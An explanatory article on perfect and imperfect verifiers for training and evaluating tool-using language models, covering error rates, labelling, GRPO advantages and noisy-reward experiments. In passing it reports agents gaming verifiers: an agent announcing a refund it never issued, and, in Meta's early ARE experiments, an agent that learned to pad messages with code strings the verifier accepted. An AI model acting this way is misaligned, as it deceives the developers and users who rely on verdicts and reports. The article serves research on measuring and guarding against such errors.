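# Perfect and imperfect verifiers in training and evaluating tool-using language models

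## What a verifier does, and what changes when it is not an oracle

A verifier is whatever decides whether a language model's attempt at a task succeeded. It can be a program, a suite of software tests, a second model or a person. Developers rely on verifiers to train models by trial and error and to measure how good the trained models are. Verifiers matter most for models that use tools, which can call outside functions to search a database, send an email or run code, because a single attempt may run to dozens of steps and few people have time to read them all. Research on these models often uses a hand-coded checker and treats its verdicts as correct. A company that deploys such a model usually has something weaker, perhaps a checker that makes mistakes or a paid reviewer with limited hours, and sometimes has no check at all. Researchers don't yet know how much of what they learn with trusted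 checkers holds in deployment.

The ideal verifier is an oracle, whose verdict everyone takes as the truth about the task as specified. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, describe the perfect verifier as the ideal behind much current training but add that it does not exist in practice. Some tasks come close to having one, such as multiple-choice questions or competition problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, but most work that people would give a tool-using model is nothing like these tasks.

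### One refund, step by step

In an invented example, an agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her 40 dollars back. The language model cannot see the shop's records directly, so a surrounding program gives it the customer's message, the shop's refund rules and a list of functions it may call. The model writes a call to look up the order. The program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, showing that the kettle was delivered nine days ago and paid for by card. The rules allow refunds on damaged goods within 30 days, once the customer has confirmed. The agent asks her to confirm, and she says yes. The model then writes a second call, which issues a refund of 40 dollars to that card. Unlike the lookup, this call changes the shop's database by adding a refund record. The agent then tells the customer that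 the money will arrive within five days.

An episode runs from the request to the final reply. The model being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing the next output given everything so far in the episode.

An agent's reply and the database are separate pieces of evidence, and they can conflict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database.

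*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test bed very similar to the invented shop. Its retail part has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 functions, seven of which can change records. A second language model plays the customer. Each of the 115 retail tasks has a hidden annotation that lists the database changes that should result and, if the customer has a question, the facts the reply must contain. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much each of two options would save her. The conversation may take any course, but the reward is 1 only if the final database exactly matches the goal database and the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise it is 0.

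### Reward, selection and scoring

Verifiers supply the reward during a model's training, guide choices while the model is in use, and support evaluation (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-as-a-Verifier*).

In training, the verdict on each refund episode makes the model more or less likely to behave that way again. In evaluation, the developer runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks and reports the share of accepted episodes. The same checker is often used for both. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) used 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark, for training and a pool of 34 for evaluation. The reward was the benchmark's pass-or-fail database check. Using one checker for both is convenient, but if it misses a kind of error, training doesn't penalize that error and the score doesn't reveal it.

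In selection, by contrast, the model makes several attempts at the same task and the verifier picks one to deliver. Sun and colleagues took five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. At least one attempt had passed the official tests on 86 of the tasks, so no selector could succeed on more than 86. A verifier built from language-model agents, which ran their own checks on the delivered files, ranked a passing attempt first or tied for first on 80. This slightly overstates how well the method selects, because all five attempts had passed on 50 tasks and any choice would have succeeded. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, it succeeded on 30. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) likewise compares the success rate of its verifier's picks with that of a single attempt and with the upper bound an oracle would reach on the same attempts. For the refund agent,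 selection only makes sense if the attempts happen in a copy of the database, because the shop cannot issue five real refunds and then keep the best one.

### What different verifiers can see

The main kinds of verifier differ in the evidence that they read, and their typical mistakes follow from that.

| Verifier | What it reads | A mistake it could make on a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The database after the episode, compared with a goal state | Accepts a refund that the customer never confirmed |
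| Answer matching | The reply, compared with a reference answer | Rejects "forty dollars" where the key has "40" |
| Unit tests | The behaviour of code on chosen inputs | Accepts a refund script that breaks on an untested currency |
| Model judge | Whatever text, records or screenshots its prompt includes | Accepts "your refund is on its way" when no refund exists |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer opens and has time to read | Misses a wrong amount deep in a long record |

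Programs are fast, use little compute and give repeatable results, but they can reject a correct attempt that takes an unexpected form. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a string comparison that rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the answer key has the equivalent expression (6 − e²)/(6e²). Tests on code can instead accept a wrong program, because passing a finite set of tests does not prove that a program is right on every input.

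Model judges handle varied wording better but are easier to mislead. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge may overlook evidence scattered across an episode's record and final state, or may accept the agent's own report of success. *ARE* (2025), which presents Meta's platform for building simulated environments, compares two verifiers on 450 hand-labelled episodes from a simulated smartphone. When a language model received all the agent's actions and the criteria in one prompt, only 53% of the episodes it accepted were real successes. The share rose to 99% when the same model judged only free text, such as the body of an email, and exact comparison handled everything else. That result depends on annotators having already written down every correct action for each task.

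In practice, developers combine these methods. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, one program checks that the refund record exists, another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount to 100 or less, and a model judges whether the reply explained the resolution clearly.

People are still the usual reference for judging all other verifiers, but they miss failures too. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had annotators judge 106 web-browsing episodes and then showed them an automatic verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had first missed. The study's design cannot rule out that annotators also made some of the changes because they deferred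 to a confident explanation.

### Noise, cost and absence

Real verifiers depart from the oracle through noise, cost or absence, and the remedies differ enough that it helps to keep them apart.

A noisy verifier gets some verdicts wrong. Its errors may be random or may correlate with some feature of the task or the output, and this difference matters a lot in training.

Sometimes a good verdict is available but takes too much reviewer time to obtain for every episode. If a reviewer at the shop needs five minutes for each refund, 1,000 episodes take 83 hours, and a training run can produce many times that number of episodes. Deployed systems still rely on such reviewers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that, of 31 respondents with deployed agents, 74% used human review, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules, with more than one answer allowed. Every team that the researchers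 interviewed about model judges combined them with human review. Two of these teams said that experts review the cases where the judge's confidence is low, along with a random sample of the rest.

Absence means that no verdict arrives, or that it arrives too late to be useful. According to the same interviews, coding agents are a rare case because their output can be compiled and tested, while most agents run without any fast automatic signal. One insurance team learned of its agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patient approvals.

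The final-state check shows why verifiers are so often absent outside the laboratory. It works in a benchmark because the people who wrote the customer's request also wrote the goal database. A real customer's request comes without one. To produce it, somebody at the shop would have to read the order, apply the refund rules and work out the correct refund, which is the job the shop wanted the agent to do. On live traffic, deployers therefore often cannot use the check that researchers trust most.

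### An oracle for what, exactly?

Even a program that never malfunctions is an oracle only for the conditions its developers wrote down. Yao and colleagues note that a score of 1 under their reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the rules require, and the final database would be the same as if the customer had agreed.

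The written specification can also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's rules. The attempt gave the user a better result but did not meet the benchmark's definition of success. The smartphone tasks in *ARE* assume a single correct set of actions, so an agent fails if it sends the right message through the wrong one of two messaging apps. Formal proof can have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

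Reasonable people can disagree about what the user wanted. Rosset and colleagues judge success by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that such a user would accept a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 but not an unrequested warranty in the shopping cart. When they applied their guidelines to 30 episodes that another benchmark's annotators had labelled successful, they counted eight as failures. Different standards could explain this disagreement even if both groups were careful. Audits of established benchmarks have also found faults in both the tasks and the checkers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) labels broken tasks separately so that they don't count against the agent.

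A more accurate verifier can fix wrong verdicts under a good specification, but if the specification itself is bad, the task has to be rewritten. Error rates measure only how often the verifier misjudges against a given standard, so they are meaningful only once that standard is fixed. For the refund agent, a verdict counts as correct here if a careful auditor would reach it given unlimited time, the complete record, the customer's request and the shop's written rules.

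### Counting the errors

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refund requests and the auditor finds that 600 episodes truly succeeded. An automatic verifier has judged the same episodes.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Truly failed | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed episodes that the verifier accepts: 80 of 400, or 20%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful episodes that it rejects: 60 of 600, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted episodes that truly succeeded: 540 of 620, or 87%. Youden's index, written J, combines the two error rates:

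$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} = 1 - 0.20 - 0.10 = 0.70$$

An oracle has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts successes and failures at the same rate has a J of 0, whatever that rate is. A negative J means that the verifier accepts failures at a higher rate than successes.

Unlike the other three measures, precision depends on the agent as well as the verifier. If a weak agent succeeds on only 100 of 1,000 requests, the same verifier accepts 90 of the successes and 180 of the 900 failures. Precision drops to 33%, even though both error rates stay the same.

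J also has a limitation, because it treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable. On 140 web-browsing episodes with human labels, Rosset and colleagues' verifier had an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 32%. Its J of 0.67 is close to the refund verifier's, but nearly all its mistakes are rejections of good work. An older judge in the same comparison accepted 45% of the failures and rejected 24% of the successes, for a J of 0.31.

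The verifier in the example reports a success rate of 62%, and the true rate is 60%. A manager who compared only these two numbers would conclude that the verifier is excellent, although 140 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The 80 false acceptances and the 60 false rejections nearly cancel in the total. In general,

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{FPR} + J \times \text{true rate} = 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.62$$

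With these error rates, the observed and true rates are equal only when the true rate is two thirds, and they are close at 60% because 60% is near that value. For the weak agent, the observed rate would be 27% when the true rate is 10%. Agreement between totals is therefore poor evidence that a verifier judges individual episodes correctly, and both training and selection depend on those judgments.

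Published error rates can't be compared by name alone, because papers use the same names for different ratios. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a "false-negative rate" of 5.2% for its judge, but this is the share of rejected episodes that had in fact succeeded (25 of 480). The same ratio in the refund table is 60 of 380, or 16%, while the FNR is 10%. Rosset and colleagues report a false positive rate of about 0.27, based on eight disputed episodes out of 30, but all 30 were accepted episodes, so the figure is one minus precision.

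### Turning verdicts into training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model directly on an automatic verifier's output. The model attempts a task, the verifier returns a reward, typically 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and training updates the model's parameters to make the outputs in rewarded attempts more probable. Nobody has to write a correct episode for the model to copy. Earlier practice took the reward from a separate model trained on human preferences, which RLVR replaces with a programmatic check. Gupta and Joshi credit the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which was trained using RLVR with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

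GRPO addresses a simple difficulty. A reward of 1 on an easy refund says little about the quality of the attempt, while a reward of 1 on a request that usually defeats the agent says a lot. The algorithm therefore samples a group of G attempts at the same task and scores each against the others. The advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

where r_i is the reward of that attempt, m is the mean of the G rewards in the group, s is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts at the cracked-kettle request, each accepted attempt gets about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts six, the accepted ones get only +0.58 and the two rejected ones −1.73. When all eight receive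 the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. In the standard form of the algorithm every word that the model wrote in an attempt shares the attempt's advantage, so a courteous greeting in a rejected episode loses probability along with the wrong refund that followed it.

The formula uses the verifier's verdicts whether or not they are correct. If all eight attempts at a harder request fail, the group contributes nothing under an oracle. But if the verifier wrongly accepts one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, larger than any in the groups above, and the other seven get −0.38. At an FPR of 20%, with independent errors, the verifier accepts at least one of eight failures 83% of the time. If it accepts a different sort of failure each time, the effects on training largely cancel over many groups. If it always accepts the same sort,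 such as an agent announcing a refund and never issuing it, the effects add up. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. They searched for studies up to September 2026 and found none on how verification of tool-using agents fares in training, so the evidence on what these errors do to a model comes mostly from mathematics and short programs.

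## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

How much a verifier's errors matter in training depends on how common they are and on whether it accepts failures or rejects successes. The counts in the refund table came from an auditor who judged all 1,000 episodes, which is impractical for almost everyone. A developer can get close to the same figures with a few hundred labels, but only by choosing the episodes carefully and doing some arithmetic afterwards.

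### Choosing and labelling the episodes

The developer first writes down what counts as success, including in borderline cases. For the refund agent, the developer would specify whether "sure, whatever" counts as confirmation and whether a correct refund with a rude reply counts as success. Without written criteria, reviewers may decide such questions differently from one day to the next, and the inconsistency then looks like verifier error.

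The developer then sorts the episodes by the verifier's verdict and draws a random sample from each group for labeling. Both groups need enough labels because one is used to find wrong acceptances and the other to find wrong rejections. A single random sample from all the episodes would also be valid, but it can include very few from one group. If a verifier accepts 95% of episodes, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20 rejections.

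Reviewers should label blind, because people defer to a confident verdict. The developer shuffles the two samples together and hides the verifier's verdict, its explanation and the version of the agent. Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed about a sixth of their labels after reading an automatic verifier's reasoning. Many of those changes were probably corrections, but nobody can tell which. A sensible compromise is to record the blind label, let reviewers look again after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and keep both answers.

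Reviewers also make mistakes, which makes this method less reliable for more accurate verifiers. Suppose reviewers wrongly pass 2% of failed episodes. In a sample of 200 rejected refunds, that adds about three wrong rejections to the count, which is tolerable if the verifier has made 32. But if the verifier were wrong on only 1% of its rejections, the reviewers' mistakes would outnumber its own. Having two people independently label some of the same episodes gives a rough idea of how often reviewers are wrong.

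### From labels to error rates

In the refund example, the verifier accepted 620 episodes, of which 80 were failures. A sample of 200 should therefore contain about 26 wrong acceptances. It rejected 380 episodes, of which 60 were successes, so 200 labels from that pile should contain about 32 wrong rejections. The developer sees only the 26 and the 32, and has to scale each up to the size of its pile:

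$$\text{wrong acceptances} \approx 620 \times \frac{26}{200} \approx 81, \qquad \text{wrong rejections} \approx 380 \times \frac{32}{200} \approx 61$$

That leaves about 539 correct acceptances and 319 correct rejections, which gives

$$\text{FPR} \approx \frac{81}{81 + 319} \approx 20\%, \qquad \text{FNR} \approx \frac{61}{61 + 539} \approx 10\%$$

Without the scaling, the estimated FPR is too low and the estimated FNR is too high. The 400 labels contain 194 failures, of which the verifier accepted 26, and 206 successes, of which it rejected 32. Dividing these counts directly gives an FPR of 13% and an FNR of 16%. These rates are wrong because the sample covers more than half of the rejected pile but only a third of the accepted one.

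Even when the rates are calculated correctly, 400 labels leave considerable uncertainty. The 95% intervals are about 14% to 26% for the FPR, 7% to 13% for the FNR and 0.62 to 0.77 for J. At five minutes an episode, labeling takes 33 hours, and halving the width of the intervals would take four times as many labels.

The FNR is especially hard to measure when the agent is weak. If the agent succeeds on only 100 of 1,000 requests, the same verifier rejects 730 episodes, and just 10 of those rejections are wrong. A sample of 200 rejections would include about three wrong ones. The estimated FNR would be close to the true 10%, but its 95% interval would run from about 2% to 26%. Developers often face this situation at the start of training, when successes are rare.

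### When the sample shows no errors

Suppose the reviewers check 200 accepted episodes and find nothing wrong. Some of the other acceptances could still be wrong. If the true share of wrong ones is p, the probability that n independent draws miss them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the developer checks 200 acceptances and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of acceptances are wrong.

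This limit applies to the share of acceptances that are wrong (one minus precision), and the limit on the FPR can be looser. If the refund verifier had passed this test, 1.5% of its 620 acceptances would be about 9 episodes. With about 320 failures correctly rejected, those 9 would make the FPR nearly 3%. To show that the FPR itself is below 1%, the developer would need to test the verifier on 300 known failures and have it reject every one.

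### How Meta checked the ARE verifier

Meta used this procedure to validate the verifier in *ARE*, the platform with the simulated smartphone. For each task, annotators write down the smallest set of state-changing actions that solves it. The verifier checks that the agent used the same state-changing tools as the annotated solution, each the same number of times, and then tries to match each annotated action to one of the agent's. It uses a language model only to check free text. Actions that depend on one another must come in the right order, and timed actions must fall within a tolerance. The verifier doesn't limit how much the agent searches and reads.

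Meta's researchers first tested the verifier on artificial cases. They altered the annotated solutions, which are correct by definition, in ways they knew would either keep them valid or break them, and checked whether the verifier's verdict matched. In a refund task, for example, rewording the agent's last message should not change the verdict, but changing the refund amount should. Developers can repeat these tests after every change to the verifier, but the tests catch only mistakes that somebody anticipated, and the altered solutions may not resemble anything a real agent does.

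The researchers therefore also used the 450 hand-labelled episodes, which came from agents running on various models. The judge that received everything in one prompt and the ARE verifier both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| | ARE verifier | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Recall (1 − FNR) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| FNR | 5% | 17% |
| FPR, derived | under 1% | about 33% |
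| J, derived | about 0.94 | about 0.50 |

*ARE* gives no FPR, but the three published ratios determine it. If a share s of the episodes were successes, then

$$1 - \text{agreement} = s\left[\text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} + (1 - \text{recall})\right]$$

The first term in the bracket counts wrong acceptances and the second counts wrong rejections. For the prompted judge, the left side is 0.28 and s is about 0.31. That means there were roughly 140 successes and 310 failures, and the judge accepted about 100 of the failures. The same calculation gives one or two wrong acceptances for the ARE verifier. With so few, its true FPR could be as high as 2%.

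These figures are very good, but they have limits. The labels record the verdict the verifier should return, so the figures measure how faithfully it applies the annotated solution, not whether a user would have been satisfied. They also depend on the model that compares the free text. When the researchers switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 but kept the prompts tuned for Llama, precision fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, but recall fell from 0.95 to 0.89, which roughly doubles the FNR. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the benchmark built with the platform, reports the same main results from the same 450 episodes, so the two papers are not independent confirmations.

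### Which way different verifiers err

Most published error rates come from mathematics, where an answer key makes answers easy to label. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected answers from several models. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the key. To check these labels, two people judged 1,000 examples, and agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers tested three widely used answer-matching programs against the labels. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied a matching program and a model as verifiers, and Gupta and Joshi quote the verifiers' error rates on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

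| Verifier | Material | FPR | FNR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Four maths datasets | Not given; precision at least 0.99 | 5–22% | Huang and colleagues |
| Answer matching | General science | Not given; precision at least 0.98 | 42–65% | Huang and colleagues |
| Answer matching | MATH-500 | None observed | 10.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| Model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Cai and colleagues |
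| Prompted model judge | Smartphone tasks | About 33% | 17% | *ARE* |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Correct and artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | Gupta and Joshi |

Answer matching mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, since a wrong answer seldom matches the key. Error rates vary a lot between matching programs. On the hardest of the four maths datasets, the three programs rejected 22%, 14% and 12% of the same correct answers, so a developer has to measure the error rate of the program in use rather than rely on a general figure for answer matching.

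Precision depends on how often the model is right, so the high precision in these studies is a little less reassuring than it looks. If 80% of the answers were correct, a program with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88 would still accept nearly 4% of the wrong ones.

A much-quoted figure for false rejections comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a model answer each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times, then kept the 226,000 correctly formatted answers that a matching program had rejected. Two language models re-examined these answers and agreed that 38.5% were correct. A manual check of 200 of these supposed false rejections found one mistake. The check did not cover answers that either model had judged wrong, so the true share may be higher.

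The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, like the 16% in the refund example, not an FNR. The paper's abstract obscures this by describing it as a share of the model's responses. Four attempts per problem gave about a million answers in total. If the program rightly accepted nearly all the rest, the FNR was about 10%. It was higher if many of the rest were badly formatted or wrong. This estimate is in line with the other results for answer matching in mathematics.

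Test suites with too few tests err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9% when Liu and colleagues expanded its tests 80-fold. They also cite Zhang's comparison of the original tests of MBPP, a similar set, with a larger suite. The original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that the larger suite rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of these accepted programs were wrong. A stricter verifier is therefore a poor substitute for labels, since treating the larger suite as always correct would have about doubled the estimate of false acceptances.

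Model judges also wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. The two in the table have almost identical error rates, but this is probably a coincidence, because one judged maths answers and the other judged actions on a smartphone. The reward model, a network that scores answers, is an exception, with far more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. However, the wrong answers it judged were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot than a model's real mistakes. Rosset and colleagues' web-browsing verifier is another exception.

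Tests have exceptions too. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rajan found that when language models wrote replacement tests for faulty coding tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects depends more on what it examines and who built it than on its family. For the refund agent, a final-state check that compares the whole database could reject a good refund because of an irrelevant timestamp difference, while one that looks only for a refund record would accept a refund of the wrong amount.

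### Errors that come in clusters

The intervals above assume that labels are independent, but labels for several attempts at the same task are not, because whatever causes the verifier to err on one attempt is likely to do so on others. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis by Xin of answer-checking failures across eight attempts at each task, which found an intraclass correlation of 0.53. This measure is 0 when failures are unrelated within a task and 1 when the check fails on either all of a task's attempts or none of them. They add that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, but the cause makes no difference for sampling.

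A standard formula shows what the clustering costs. With m attempts per task and an intraclass correlation ρ, a sample is worth fewer independent labels by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 7 \times 0.53 \approx 4.7$$

If the 200 accepted refund episodes came from only 25 requests with eight attempts each, they would carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. The margin of error on the share of wrong acceptances would grow from about 5 percentage points to 10. If the reviewers found no errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 7% instead of 1.5%. Labeling one attempt from each of many tasks avoids this problem.

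Judges also make correlated mistakes. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 98% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli's estimate that a panel of nine leading models is equivalent to about two independent votes, and that more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to a truly independent panel. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is correct. A developer who uses one set of models to label episodes for testing another set may miss errors that both sets share, so people should provide some of the labels.

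### Error rates that move

A verifier's measured error rate depends on the tasks and the agent that produced the episodes, so it can change when either changes, even if the verifier stays the same.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this directly. They used 15 language models both to solve problems and to judge the solutions, without showing the judges the correct answers. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its FPR therefore rose from 32% to 83%. Even if it had accepted every correct solution by the stronger model, its J could not have exceeded 0.17.

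The comparison used only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once, so the strong model was not simply failing on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to strong models tending to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, whereas weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips. The overall pattern held for nearly all the judges and in two other fields.

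These results compare different models, so they don't show what happens over a single training run. A policy that improves during training may or may not come to make the same well-hidden mistakes. The judges also had no answer key, which would have made many of the mistakes easy to catch. For verifiers that do have a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi treat drift of this kind as a hypothesis, but Huang and colleagues found a smaller change in the other direction for answer matching. The matching programs recognized an average of 92% of the correct answers from strong reasoning models, a lower share than for weaker models.

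A verifier's error rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The survey quotes results from Zhou and colleagues in which judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct answers when their own were wrong. If a developer gives an agent harder tasks as it improves, the FNR of such a judge would rise for that reason alone.

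Few studies report error rates from inside a training run. Xu and colleagues re-examined every attempt that two models made while learning from a matching program's rewards and found that false rejections averaged about 20% of attempts. This is much higher than most of the maths results in the table, and the choice of training problems probably explains part of the difference. The researchers picked problems with low measured success rates, which can occur because a problem is hard or because the program rejects correct answers to it.

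Developers can monitor the FNR with little compute by continuously re-checking some rejections. Cai and colleagues send a random fraction of them to a small language model at each training step, then scale up the number it overturns to estimate the total. With the refund verifier, a developer might re-check 38 of the 380 rejections, expect the model to overturn about six, and infer 60 wrong rejections in total. The method treats all acceptances as correct, so it would put the FNR at 60 out of 680, or 9%, instead of the true 10%. That is accurate enough to notice a change if the second model is reliable.

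Re-checking rejections doesn't find wrong acceptances, which can also appear midway through training. In Meta's early experiments with *ARE*, an agent learned to fill its messages with strings of code that the first version of the verifier accepted. A sample taken before training would have contained few, if any, such messages. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For the refund agent, that means another 33 hours of labelling. If the shop can't spare that time, its reviewers should probably start with the newly accepted episodes, since training reinforces those.

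## What random verifier errors do to training

If a verifier's errors are random, a developer can measure its two error rates and use a short calculation to roughly predict how the errors will affect training. An error is random when its probability depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, and not on the task or on anything the agent wrote. Few real verifiers err this way, but researchers understand the mathematics of random errors best, and experimenters can create them by randomly flipping some of a trusted checker's verdicts.

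### The average reward and the advantage gap

A failed refund episode earns a reward of 1 only if the verifier wrongly accepts it, so its average reward is the FPR, 0.20. A successful episode earns 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − FNR, or 0.90. The difference between the two is J. If r* is the reward that an oracle would give (1 for success and 0 for failure), then

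$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J \times r^*$$

This is the earlier formula for the observed success rate, applied to a single episode. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so the constant FPR term cancels and only the J term remains. On average, the reward for a successful refund is 0.7 higher than for a failed one, compared with 1 higher under an oracle.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Let a be the agent's chance of success on the task and q the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. For a large group, the gap between the average advantage of a successful attempt and that of a failed one is

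$$\text{gap} = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \text{FPR} + J \times a$$

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so suppose that the refund agent has a 60% chance of success on every request. Then q is 0.62, σ is 0.485 and the gap is 0.70/0.485, or 1.44. With an oracle, q is 0.60, σ is 0.490 and the gap is 2.04. The noisy verifier's gap is therefore 71% of the oracle's, almost equal to its J of 0.70.

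The share of the signal that survives also depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the same verifier, that share is smaller when the agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

| Agent's chance of success | Gap with an oracle | Gap with the refund verifier | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 60% | 2.04 | 1.44 | 71% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |

With an oracle verifier, a rare success among many failures gets a large advantage. A noisy verifier wrongly accepts some of the failures, which keeps the standard deviation of the rewards high and makes the rare success stand out less.

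### Rate, not fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned the gap into a prediction for a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the agent either succeeds or fails at a task, and its chance of success changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, [a(1-a)]^2$$

where t counts training steps and η is the learning rate. One factor of a(1 − a) is there because GRPO needs both successes and failures to compare. The other is there because the same push on a model's internal scores moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

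Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the chance of success rises or falls. If J is above 0, the chance of success climbs towards 100%. If J is 0, it only drifts randomly because of sampling. If J is below 0, it falls towards 0. The size of J affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", meaning that a verifier with a positive J takes the agent to the same chance of success as an oracle would, but more slowly.

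The delay depends on how much the agent has to improve. Rad and colleagues suggest that training with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. For the refund verifier, the same rule gives 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times as many. Solving the equation gives about 1.6 times as many steps to climb from 60% to 90% success, and about 2.7 times as many to reach 99%. The delay grows with the target because of false negatives. When the agent succeeds 99% of the time, more than nine in ten of the verifier's rejections are wrong, so the few real failures are hard to pick out. In the limit, the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a success, but only 1/t if it sometimes does.

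The result rests on several assumptions:

- The errors are random, and J stays positive throughout training.
- Each update is small and uses fresh attempts from the current model.
- Groups are large enough for averages to describe them. Smaller groups add random fluctuations that shrink with the square root of the group size.
- The agent sometimes succeeds already. If its chance of success is exactly 0, training has nothing to reinforce.
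- Nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point, although many training setups include such a pull.

The equation also describes a single training task in isolation, so it doesn't by itself predict how the agent will do on new requests.

### The test on programming tasks

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems with unit tests, sampled eight attempts at each, and flipped the tests' verdicts independently for each attempt. They ran each condition five times with different random seeds, making two passes over the problems each time. They then scored the models on 594 other problems without flipping the verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these on the first attempt.

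| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time. The collapse in the last row is steeper than its slightly negative J would suggest, perhaps partly because the model wrote longer answers as it got worse and hit the length limit. The training software gives such answers a reward of 0 whether or not they were on the right track, and these extra rejections would have lowered the real J further.

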